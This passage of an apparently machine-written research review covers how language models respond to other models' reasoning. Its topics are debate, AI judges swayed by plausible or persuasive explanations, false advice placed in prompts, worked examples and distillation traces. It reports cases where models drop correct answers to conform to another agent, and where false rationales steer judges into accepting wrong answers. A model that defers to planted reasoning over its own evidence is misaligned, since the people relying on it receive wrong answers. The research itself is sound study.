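| Machine learning, 110 | Gemma-2 | 95% | 97% | 4 | 2 |
| Networking, 98 | Phi-3 | 84% | 92% | 11 | 3 |
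| Networking, 98 | Gemma-2 | 91% | 90% | 5 | 6 |

Over the three subjects, Phi-3 corrected 37 errors and made 6 new ones, while Gemma-2 corrected 14 and made 10. The difference comes partly from where each model started. If a is the initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that the exchange corrects, and e is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × e

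On networking, Gemma-2 corrected 5 of its 9 wrong answers (56%) but changed 6 of its 89 right answers to wrong ones (7%). Its accuracy therefore changed by 0.09 × 0.56 − 0.91 × 0.07, or about −0.01. When a model is usually right, even a low rate of new errors can cancel out a high rate of corrections, because the error rate applies to many more answers.

Much of Phi-3's improvement may come from access to a better model's answers. Gemma-2 alone got 245 of the 266 questions right, and Phi-3 got 252 right after the exchange. A third model, Llama 3.2, then read the revised answers and the original reasoning and chose a final answer, but got only 250 right. Sakib and Das did not test whether Phi-3 would have improved as much by reconsidering its answers on its own or by seeing Gemma-2's answers without the reasoning.

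*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes both of those controls, in a debate among five agents on MMLU-Pro. It identifies 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only the others' answers, but adopted another agent's answer after reading the reasoning. The agent went from a wrong answer to the right one in 30% of these cases, from right to wrong in 34%, and from one wrong answer to another in 36%. The reasoning changed the agents' answers but did not reliably improve them, and the group as a whole gained no accuracy. These percentages don't describe debate in general, because the 487 cases exclude answers that changed without the reasoning.

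Other studies of debate also give little reason to assume that revised answers are better. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), most agents that began with a wrong answer did not correct it, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a panel's labels with those of a single reference model on three datasets about whether evidence supports a text. Where the two differed, the panel was right 54%, 50% and 30% of the time. Using a different reference model reversed some of the study's results, so these figures don't show the effect of debate alone.

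A message from another agent can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In an example from *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked which film director, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. Without a message from another agent, it correctly chose Richter, who was born in Connecticut. It then received an analysis that ended by choosing Wang, who was born in Hong Kong. DeepSeek's trace included the evidence about both birthplaces and described the other agent's choice as odd, but the model still adopted that choice "for consistency". A clearer explanation would probably not have helped, because the model already had the evidence it needed to reject the answer.

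## Can a plausible explanation make another model accept a wrong answer?

When models exchange reasoning, the receiving model usually sees a new answer together with an explanation for it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the explanation by changing it while keeping the answer the same.

### One answer, several explanations

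The experiment used 14 judge models from five families, ranging from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The judges had no reference answer, so they had to check the proposed answer against the image. The 180 main questions involved medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied the proposed answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

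GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations, in 80 to 100 words each. For the chain-of-thought rationales, it reasoned about the image and gave its answer in the same output. For the plain justifications, it was given the answer and explained why that answer was right. In one justification, it wrote that Ethiopia was second lowest on a chart of GDP per capita because, at the right-hand end, Ethiopia's line was just above Pakistan's, which was lowest. The researchers also had the model rewrite the rationales using 41 persuasion techniques. They added two controls: a vacuous text about examining the image carefully, with nothing specific to the question, and a mismatched rationale from another question in the same field.

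| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain-of-thought rationale | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched rationale | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Rationales cut the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 13.8 percentage points and plain justifications cut it by 12.7, so it made little difference whether GPT-5.4 mini had reasoned its way to the answer or justified it afterwards. Even among the wrong answers that the judges called definitely incorrect without an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with the vacuous text.

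Because the judges also rejected fewer right answers, their average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, and a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice a problem. But only 47% of the proposed answers were right, while the judges accepted about 67% without explanations and 79% with rationales. A developer who counted every accepted answer as correct would therefore overestimate the share of right answers in both cases, and by much more with rationales.

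### Worse judgement or a lower bar?

A judge that accepts more right answers and more wrong ones may have become worse at telling them apart, or may only have lowered its standard for accepting an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as whether a faint tone was present, separates these possibilities. It assumes that the judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it seems. The scores of right and wrong answers form overlapping bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for right answers. The judge accepts an answer if its score exceeds a cutoff.

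Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A judge that is only guessing has a d′ of 0. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres. If c is negative, the cutoff lies below the midpoint and the judge leans towards accepting. If R_w is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R_r is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

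d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_r)

c = ½ × [z(R_w) + z(R_r)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. The mean rejection rates without an explanation give

d′ = −0.19 − (−0.73) = 0.54 and c = ½ × (−0.19 − 0.73) = −0.46

and with a chain-of-thought rationale they give

d′ = −0.57 − (−1.19) = 0.62 and c = ½ × (−0.57 − 1.19) = −0.88

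After the judges saw the rationales, their criterion shifted by −0.42, a large move towards acceptance, while their discriminability rose by less than 0.1. They were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones both before and after.

Cai and colleagues report a slightly larger shift of −0.45 because they calculated the criterion, c, for each judge and then averaged the results. The order matters because z does not change linearly with the rejection rate. A fall from 50% to 40% moves z by 0.25, but a fall from 15% to 5% moves it by 0.61. With rationales, Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate fell from 20.7% to 2.4% for right answers and from 40.6% to 12.5% for wrong ones, which moved its criterion by −1.04. Averaging the rates first reduces the effect of extreme cases like this. The researchers' 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.10 to +0.31, so a modest improvement is possible.

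Cai and colleagues describe the shift as a lower threshold for accepting an answer. But the theory predicts the same numbers if the threshold didn't change and the explanations made every answer, right or wrong, look better by the same amount. In either case, the explanations gave the judges little or no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What the explanation has to contain

The controls suggest that the content of the explanation matters, not just its presence. The vacuous text moved the average criterion slightly towards rejection (+0.08). The mismatched rationales moved it strongly in that direction (+0.95), and all 14 judges shifted the same way. The judges were evidently grading the explanation along with the answer, because a mismatched rationale made them reject more than half of the right answers even though their instructions were to judge only whether the final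 answer was correct.

Deliberately persuasive arguments did no better than plain justifications. Three models rated how rhetorical the persuasive arguments were, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. The persuasive arguments kept the evidence from the original rationales, so the comparison shows that rhetoric added nothing to specific reasons but doesn't test rhetoric by itself. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found, in a text-only test with 14 older models as judges, that persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average.

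Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from accepting a wrong one. On 70 easier questions, they answered 93% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers when these came with no explanation, and about 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

Two of the 14 judges resisted plausible explanations for wrong answers on the main questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a plausible one. The mismatched rationales also affected it least, so explanations in general seem to have influenced it less. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection of wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with plain justifications, while its rejection of right answers fell, so its discriminability improved. But its discriminability also improved with the vacuous text, which contained no relevant information, so the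 reasons in the justifications probably don't fully explain the improvement.

Luna did not show the same resistance in a second test, on 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes. Plain justifications lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. The average across all 12 judges fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. Adding a red box around the object the answer named, even when it was the wrong object, lowered the average to 50.3%.

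### Instructions to the judge

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges reading persuasive arguments. The table gives the judges' average rejection rates for the two instructions that helped most, and the criterion and discriminability calculated from those averages.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Criterion | Discriminability |
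|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| Persuasive argument | 24.4% | 11.3% | −0.95 | 0.52 |
| The same, told to be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% | −0.79 | 0.55 |
| The same, told to work out its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | −0.86 | 0.51 |

Telling the judge to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 points lost to the arguments, mostly by moving the judge's criterion partway back rather than by improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect varied widely across models. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate rose by 22.7 points for wrong answers but also by 15 points for right ones, while InternVL3.5-8B hardly changed. Warning judges that the explanation might bias them made almost no difference.

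The instruction to work out an answer first may not have had a fair test, because the prompt also told the judges to output only their rating and the researchers had set any built-in reasoning to its lowest level. This left the judges little room to solve the problem. In a separate test, six open models reasoned step by step before rating. Plausible explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points when they rated directly. But reasoning first also raised their ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation, from 56 to 62. As a result, wrong answers with a plain justification averaged 73 when the models reasoned first, compared with 70 when they rated directly.

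### Text-only questions and native reasoning traces

Cai and colleagues studied image questions and short rationales written on request. Text-only judges that read a reasoning model's own trace might behave differently, since they have no image to check and the trace may reveal the model's doubts. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by having judges assess the same answers with and without their traces. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers that the judge accepted, first without the trace and then with it, for 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

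| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers | Qwen3-8B's right answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% / 86% | 84% / 96% | 23% / 91% | 74% / 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% / 29% | 89% / 83% | 17% / 87% | 94% / 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% / 23% | 91% / 75% | 18% / 94% | 78% / 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 91% / 56% | 12% / 63% | 92% / 78% |

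Qwen3-8B's traces made the weak judge accept far more wrong answers, while two of the stronger judges accepted far fewer. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence, but the traces may instead have made those judges more likely to reject any answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many more right answers, and its discriminability fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Its overall accuracy improved mainly because 77% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so a stricter judge was right more often.

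The prompt may have encouraged this strictness, because judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Qwen3-8B's traces often contain doubts, which give a judge good reason to be less sure. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, for example, the model wrote that some sources might say 1957, the reference answer, before settling on 1958.

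DeepSeek-V3.1's traces had a much worse effect. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the trace and 87% with it. The traces made GPT-4o more lenient and also removed most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with its discriminability falling from about 2.5 to 0.7. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when they are wrong, but they did not test this directly.

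A related experiment shows that judges rely on coherence. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the boiling point of water, at the start of Qwen3-8B's traces for a set of questions, 45% of which it had answered correctly. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. As with the mismatched rationales, the judges penalised answers because of text that had no bearing on them. Judges could therefore reject right answers whose traces digress and accept wrong answers whose traces are coherent.

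The shift towards acceptance isn't limited to images or to rationales written on request. Its size is less certain for current systems because the judges in this study dated from 2025 or earlier and gave verdicts without reasoning first. The questions also tested recall of facts, which a judge can't check by following the steps in an explanation. Still, newer text-only judges may not be safe, since the three that Arunkumar V tested also approved nearly every explanation when asked whether its reasons were correct.

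### The position and source of false advice

A receiving model may have to answer the question itself instead of grading an answer. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) measured how often false advice makes a model miss a question it would answer correctly alone. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, had its built-in reasoning switched off but wrote a short explanation before each answer. Ni chose 300 MMLU-Pro questions, reduced to four options each, that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. The advice was a note that named a wrong option, sometimes followed by a false rationale from Claude Opus 5.5.

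Earlier comparisons of advice in system messages, which developers write, with advice in user messages had usually also moved the advice from before the question to after it. Ni separated the effects of message type and position by placing the same note at the end of the system message, at the start of the user message, or after the answer options. Without advice, the model's error rate was 0.9%.

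| Advice | System message, before the question | User message, before the question | User message, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong option | 11% | 14% | 22% |
| The same, with a false rationale | 62% | 67% | 40% |

The false rationale did far more harm than the bare claim in every position. It did the most harm before the question, while the bare claim did the most harm after the options. Moving the note from the system message to the user message changed the error rate by only 3 to 6 points when its place relative to the question stayed the same. When Ni repeated the test with independently written prompts, the false rationale again did much more harm before the question (62%) than after the options (37%). The position of the bare claim made little difference in this test (13% and 15%), so the finding that it does the most harm after the options is less certain.

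Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points for the bare claim and 25 points with the rationale. A professor of the subject and the organiser of the session had almost the same effect. Confident wording added 16 and 27 points, respectively, compared with hedged wording. Irrelevant text in place of the rationale lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points, which fits the evidence from judges that an explanation needs relevant content to have its effect.

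These rates may not apply to other models. Ni cites research by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Switching off the built-in reasoning probably affects the rates too. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B changed its answer under adversarial pressure on 12% of questions with reasoning switched on and 30% with it off.

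A receiver that never changed its answer could not be misled by false advice, but it could not correct its own mistakes either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about legal decisions, where a judge must be open to persuasion, but not unduly so. Ni measured both resistance to false advice and correction of mistakes on 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. When the model had first answered correctly, a bare false claim led to a wrong answer in 28% of cases. Adding the model's earlier reasoning and answer to the prompt reduced this to 2%. Presenting the same text as another participant's solution worked about as well, so the protection came mostly from having a worked solution in the prompt, not from the model recognising its own work.

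Seeing its earlier reasoning also made the model less likely to correct its mistakes. When its first answer was wrong, a note that only named the right option led it to the correct answer 80% of the time without that reasoning in view, but only 23% of the time with it. Adding a true rationale to the note raised the 23% to 71%. Having a model solve a problem before it reads another model's explanation may therefore protect its correct answers, but it also makes its errors harder to correct unless the explanation includes an argument.

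## Do explanations placed in a prompt improve another model's decisions?

Developers usually put explanations in a prompt to help the receiving model. Suppose a model has to decide whether medical evidence supports the claim that masks reduce coronavirus infections. The developer can add another model's explanation of that claim, which can reveal the answer. Or the developer can add a few worked examples, which are other claims with verdicts and an explanation of each verdict. Because these explanations concern different claims, they can help only by showing the model how to do the task or what form the answer should take.

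### Explaining the case being decided

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added explanations to two classification tasks. The first used 840 items from e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The second used HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims that experts labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Four non-reasoning language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, wrote one-sentence explanations. Both datasets also include explanations written by people.

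Four small classifiers, BERT and three of its successors, were trained on items with the explanations attached. Three large language models received the explanations in the prompt without this training. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. The ranges cover the four explainers, each with two prompts.

| Author of the explanation | e-SNLI, trained classifiers | e-SNLI, untrained language models | HealthFC, trained classifiers | HealthFC, untrained language models |
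|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | +8 to +19 | −16 to −7 | +4 to +7 | −8 to +5 |
| People | +29 | +15 | +3 | −9 |

The trained classifiers improved on average in every case, although on HealthFC the standard deviations were about as large as the gains. The untrained language models mostly did worse with generated explanations. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned to use the explanations, and that the explanations may have conflicted with the models' own reasoning. The prompt also left the models little room to reason, because it asked only for a label and six keywords.

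The bigger problem is that the explainers had seen the correct label. They were instructed not to reveal or hint at it, but some did anyway. For the claim about masks, Llama 3 wrote that the evidence "supported" the claim, using the name of the correct label. Llama 3 was also the only explainer whose text raised the language models' accuracy on HealthFC, so leaked labels may account for that gain.

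The instruction may also have made some explanations misleading. One of Gemma 2's explanations for the same claim was that the evidence did not state whether the effect was large enough when many people wear masks. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that there was not enough evidence. If explainers often became vague to hide the label, this would help explain why the language models did worse, since the human explanations came with the datasets and the instruction did not affect them.

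During training, the small classifiers could have learned to detect subtler signs of the label, such as phrasing typical of refuted claims. In real use, the explainer would not know the label, so these gains poorly predict what a developer would see. The transfer experiments described earlier avoid this problem because the models that wrote the traces had to solve the questions themselves.

A model's own rationale may not help it much either. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) tested models on rating how difficult texts are to read. Generating a rationale in a separate pass doubled the cost and lowered two of the three measures of agreement on three of the four text collections. When the prompt included three worked examples, the separate rationale also lowered the correlation with the reference ratings by 0.037. Native reasoning raised that correlation by 0.116 with the same prompt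 setup, though only two of the four models could reason natively.

### Explanations in worked examples

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, studied explanations attached to worked examples. Each prompt contained six questions that the receiving model had answered wrongly, together with the correct answers. The receiving models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, none of which is a reasoning model. The benchmarks were e-SNLI and five others: commonsense questions (ECQA), sarcasm detection (SNARKS), true-or-false logical expressions, judgements about what caused an event, and school mathematics (GSM8K).

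The explanations came from the receiving model itself, from GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and from people when the dataset included human explanations. OpenAI's o3-mini is the only reasoning model in the study. The researchers gave it each question with the correct answer and asked for a short explanation, but did not use its reasoning traces. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four receiving models, with examples chosen at random. The last column gives accuracy when the models saw no examples but had to reason step by step.

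| Benchmark | No explanations | The model's own | People's | GPT-4o mini's | o3-mini's | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| SNARKS | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| Logical expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
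| GSM8K | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o mini's explanations raised average accuracy from 68.6% to 77.0%. Most of the gain came from SNARKS and the logical expressions, and accuracy on the other four benchmarks rose by an average of only 1.5 points.

Step-by-step reasoning without examples also had its largest advantage over unexplained examples on SNARKS and the logical expressions, and the other four benchmarks rank in the same order in both comparisons. This may be because the prompts with GPT-4o mini's explanations also told the receiving model to write an explanation before answering. Much of the gain may therefore come from the receiving model's own written reasoning rather than from what it learned from the explanations.

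The prompt for the models' own explanations asked for the answer first, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the explanations. Asking for the answer first could explain why the models' own explanations did so poorly on SNARKS, but not why they did well on the logical expressions.

e-SNLI was the only benchmark where GPT-4o mini's explanations lowered average accuracy. It was also the only one where the researchers again told the explainers not to hint at the answer, although the answer appeared beside the explanation in the prompt. The choice of examples mattered too. With o3-mini's explanations, Llama 70B scored 43.5% on e-SNLI with random examples and 77.4% with a different selection.

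### Explanations attached to the wrong examples

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by keeping the worked examples but replacing each explanation with a random one from the same benchmark. Each pair in the table gives accuracy with the right explanations and then with the swapped ones, calculated from the differences the researchers reported. The baselines differ from those in the previous table because the worked examples are different.

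| Benchmark | No explanations | GPT-4o mini's, right / swapped | o3-mini's, right / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4% | 77.0% / 64.6% | 76.2% / 76.0% |
| e-SNLI | 73.7% | 74.3% / 58.1% | 72.1% / 59.3% |
| SNARKS | 61.4% | 79.2% / 75.9% | 81.6% / 75.5% |
| Logical expressions | 73.2% | 92.6% / 74.5% | 91.0% / 84.0% |
| Causal judgement | 62.6% | 62.6% / 54.0% | 63.4% / 56.0% |
| GSM8K | 76.5% | 70.4% / 68.1% | 70.6% / 65.8% |

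On SNARKS, scores were about 14 points higher with swapped explanations than with none, which was most of the benefit of the original explanations. This supports the idea that the receiving models gained mainly from writing out their reasoning. On the logical expressions, more than half the benefit of o3-mini's explanations remained after the swap, but almost none of the benefit of GPT-4o mini's did. On the other four benchmarks, swapped explanations were worse than none, so the content can do harm.

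In one prompt, a swapped explanation ended with the conclusion that a logical expression was true, but the answer printed after it was "false." GPT-4o mini still evaluated the new expression correctly in its own explanation and gave the right answer.

The researchers also paired items with explanations from a different benchmark, for example by attaching explanations of sarcasm to logical expressions. Accuracy fell on all six benchmarks, by an average of 7.5 points compared with using each item's own explanation. Swapping explanations within a benchmark lowered accuracy by 10.2 points for GPT-4o mini's explanations and 6.4 for o3-mini's, so explanations from an unrelated task were not clearly more harmful than those from the same task.

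### Choosing examples by faithfulness score

A developer could try to improve the examples by choosing those with the most faithful explanations. Dhaini and colleagues tested this with two scores for the receiving models' own explanations. The composite score is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- the share of questions generated from the explanation that the model says the explanation can answer
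- whether the model changes its answer after reading a version of the explanation rewritten to support another option
- whether the model recognises that it lacks enough information when important words are missing

The edit score uses only one test. The model makes the smallest possible changes to its explanation so that it supports a different answer. It then answers the question again, given the edited explanation. The explanation passes if the answer changes as intended.

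The researchers then filled the prompts with the six highest-scoring examples. Compared with random selection, choosing examples by the composite score raised average accuracy by 1.0 point, and choosing them by the edit score raised it by 0.9. These average gains were small because losses in some combinations of model and benchmark nearly cancelled out gains in others. Selection by the composite score helped in 11 of the 24 combinations, and selection by the edit score in 13.

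The average gain from the composite score comes entirely from Llama 70B on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 55.2% to 90.2%. Without this result, the average change would be slightly negative. The explanations contributed little to the rise, because the same six problems without explanations gave 88.4%. The edit score produced a similar gain for Llama 70B on GSM8K, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 48.7% to 8.2%.

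The fairest baseline is the same examples without explanations. Over that baseline, the models' own explanations added 0.3 points on average with the composite score and 0.4 with the edit score.

On the five benchmarks other than GSM8K, choosing the examples with the lowest edit scores gave the best average accuracy, at 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for those with the highest scores and 70.9% for random ones. On GSM8K, however, choosing the lowest-scoring examples cut accuracy from 69.0% to 30.7%. Accuracy was 76.6% when the same problems came with GPT-4o mini's explanations, so the problems themselves did not cause the drop. A low edit score therefore seems to identify very bad explanations in mathematics, but not in the other tasks.

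The two scores disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48.3% of cases on ECQA and 50.4% overall. They test different claims, as the criteria discussed earlier do, but the way the researchers set the cutoff also affects these figures. An explanation counted as faithful on the composite score if it reached the 75th percentile for its model and benchmark. If p and q are the shares of explanations that the two scores label faithful, unrelated scores would disagree at a rate of

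p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

With p = 0.25 and q = 0.5, this is 50%. But if q were 0.75, the scores would disagree at least half the time even if they ranked every explanation in the same order. The disagreement rate therefore doesn't show how closely the scores are related, though it shows that a developer can't substitute one for the other.

### Faithful to its author or informative about the task

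The weak link between faithfulness scores and accuracy is less surprising given how the explanations were produced. Every example was a question that the receiving model had got wrong, and the researchers had the model explain the right answer instead of its own. Such an explanation can't faithfully describe how the model decided, because the model had chosen a different answer. The scores mostly measure whether a text controls the model's answer when the model reads it.

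Dhaini and colleagues also tried the explanations that the models had originally written for their wrong answers. These explanations could at least have been faithful. With random selection, average accuracy on the five benchmarks other than GSM8K was 4.7 points lower than with explanations of the right answers. Most of the difference came from the logical expressions, where accuracy was 17.7 points lower.

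An explanation can be faithful without being informative about the task. If the marking model's explanation in the earlier example had cited the teaching assistant's note as the reason for its mark, an observer could better predict the model's other marks, which is the test that Mayne and colleagues use. But that explanation would give a second model no information about how to mark physics. The unfaithful explanation about the Earth's tilt would be much more useful in a worked example.

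*REV* (2022) measures how informative an explanation is by comparing a model that reads the input and the explanation with one that has only the input. In simplified form, the gain for one case is

gain = log₂ p(right label | input, explanation) − log₂ p(right label | input)

If the explanation raises the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is about 0.85 bits. This calculation doesn't depend on how the explaining model reached its answer. An explanation that only states the label could produce the same gain, and *RORA* (2024) tries to correct for this by making the evaluating model unlearn the part that leaks the label.

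Sufficiency, a measure of whether the evidence is enough for the label, may not predict whether that evidence helps a classifier. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied words that people had marked as the reasons for a label. They found that sufficiency gave limited insight into how this information affected a model's performance. Adding the information sometimes improved classification in a new domain, but the results varied by task and type of model.

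### Reasoning traces as worked examples

Full solutions from a reasoning model contain more detail than o3-mini's short explanations, but strong models may not need them. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models example mathematics problems with answers written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a strong non-reasoning model. These examples usually worked better than traditional ones but rarely beat a prompt with no examples. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" often made little difference, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model, so the models seem to have mostly ignored the examples.

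Traditional worked examples helped older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B. For stronger models, some of the apparent benefit came from a scoring error. The usual scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, so it missed correct answers that the model had put in a box earlier. Examples led the models to end with the answer, which avoided this error. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the stronger models generally did at least as well without examples.

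Reasoning models can benefit from examples on other tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The examples may help by showing where one level ends and the next begins. But the comparison is between prompts with and without examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

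R1's reasoning traces made other reasoning models less accurate on hard problems. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from R1. For each question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a large collection and put them in the prompt, along with R1's traces for those problems. Adding one example lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6 to 16 points, and adding three lowered it by up to 35. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of its losses are uncertain, but all five models did worse on both benchmarks.

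Similarity between the problems was part of the cause. One worked example made two four-digit numbers as close to each other as possible by splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model copied the split and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18, without working out what divisibility requires. In other cases, the model failed to apply a method that would have worked.

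Wang and colleagues got better results by hiding the example before the model answered. The model first compared the example problem with the new one and wrote down which methods might carry over. It then reasoned about the new problem using only those notes, and answered from that reasoning. With a further step in which the model revised its reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's accuracy was 12.0 points higher on the AIME and 4.8 points higher on GPQA than without examples. R1's traces therefore contained methods that the smaller model could use, but it needed help separating them from the details of the old problem.

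## Must reasoning traces be correct to be useful as training data?

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a teacher model, collects its traces and answers, and trains a smaller student model to reproduce them token by token. The usual training loss for one example is

loss = −sum over t of log p(y_t | question, all earlier tokens)

where y_t is token t of the teacher's text and p is the probability that the student gives it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. If the trace has 1,000 tokens and the answer has five, nearly all of the training concerns the trace, and the loss doesn't depend on whether any of it is true.

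Developers usually sample several traces for each question and keep the ones that reach the correct answer, a method called rejection sampling. It doesn't check the steps leading to the answer. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang et al., 2026) notes that DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 traces for training other models.

### Wrong traces paired with right answers

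Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether the steps in a training trace need to be correct. They built the traces from rules instead of collecting them from a teacher model, so that a program could check every step. In one example, a passage lists a man's employers with dates, and the question is who else he worked for while he was at Haigazian University. The correct trace identifies the time relation ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, but both traces end with the right answer.

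The table gives the students' accuracy on questions about time (CoTemp QA), real search queries (MARCO) and simple reading puzzles (bAbI).

| Student and dataset | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
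| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Both small students did better on the questions about time with incorrect traces than with correct ones. The larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, did 2.7 points worse with incorrect traces. That gap could be chance, since there were only 950 test questions, but correct traces also gave better results in three of the four comparisons on the other datasets. Incorrect traces therefore seem to do harm in some cases but not all.

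The bigger limitation is that traces of either kind rarely helped. In five of the seven rows, students trained on answers alone beat students trained on correct traces, and in a sixth the two were almost level. The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where the student trained on answers alone scored 3.4%, so far below Llama that it may have had trouble with the answer format. It isn't surprising that false traces often do little damage on tasks where the student doesn't need a trace.

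The students' own traces were a poor guide to their answers. On bAbI, the Llama student trained on correct traces picked out the right facts in only 25% of cases but gave the right answer in 94%. The Qwen student trained on incorrect traces never picked out the right facts and still answered 95% correctly. Bhambri and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test on the two small students trained on incorrect traces. The test statistics, 0.34 and 2.93, were below the 3.84 needed to reject independence between trace accuracy and answer accuracy. They concluded that the two are independent, but failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none, and these students had been taught to write wrong traces.

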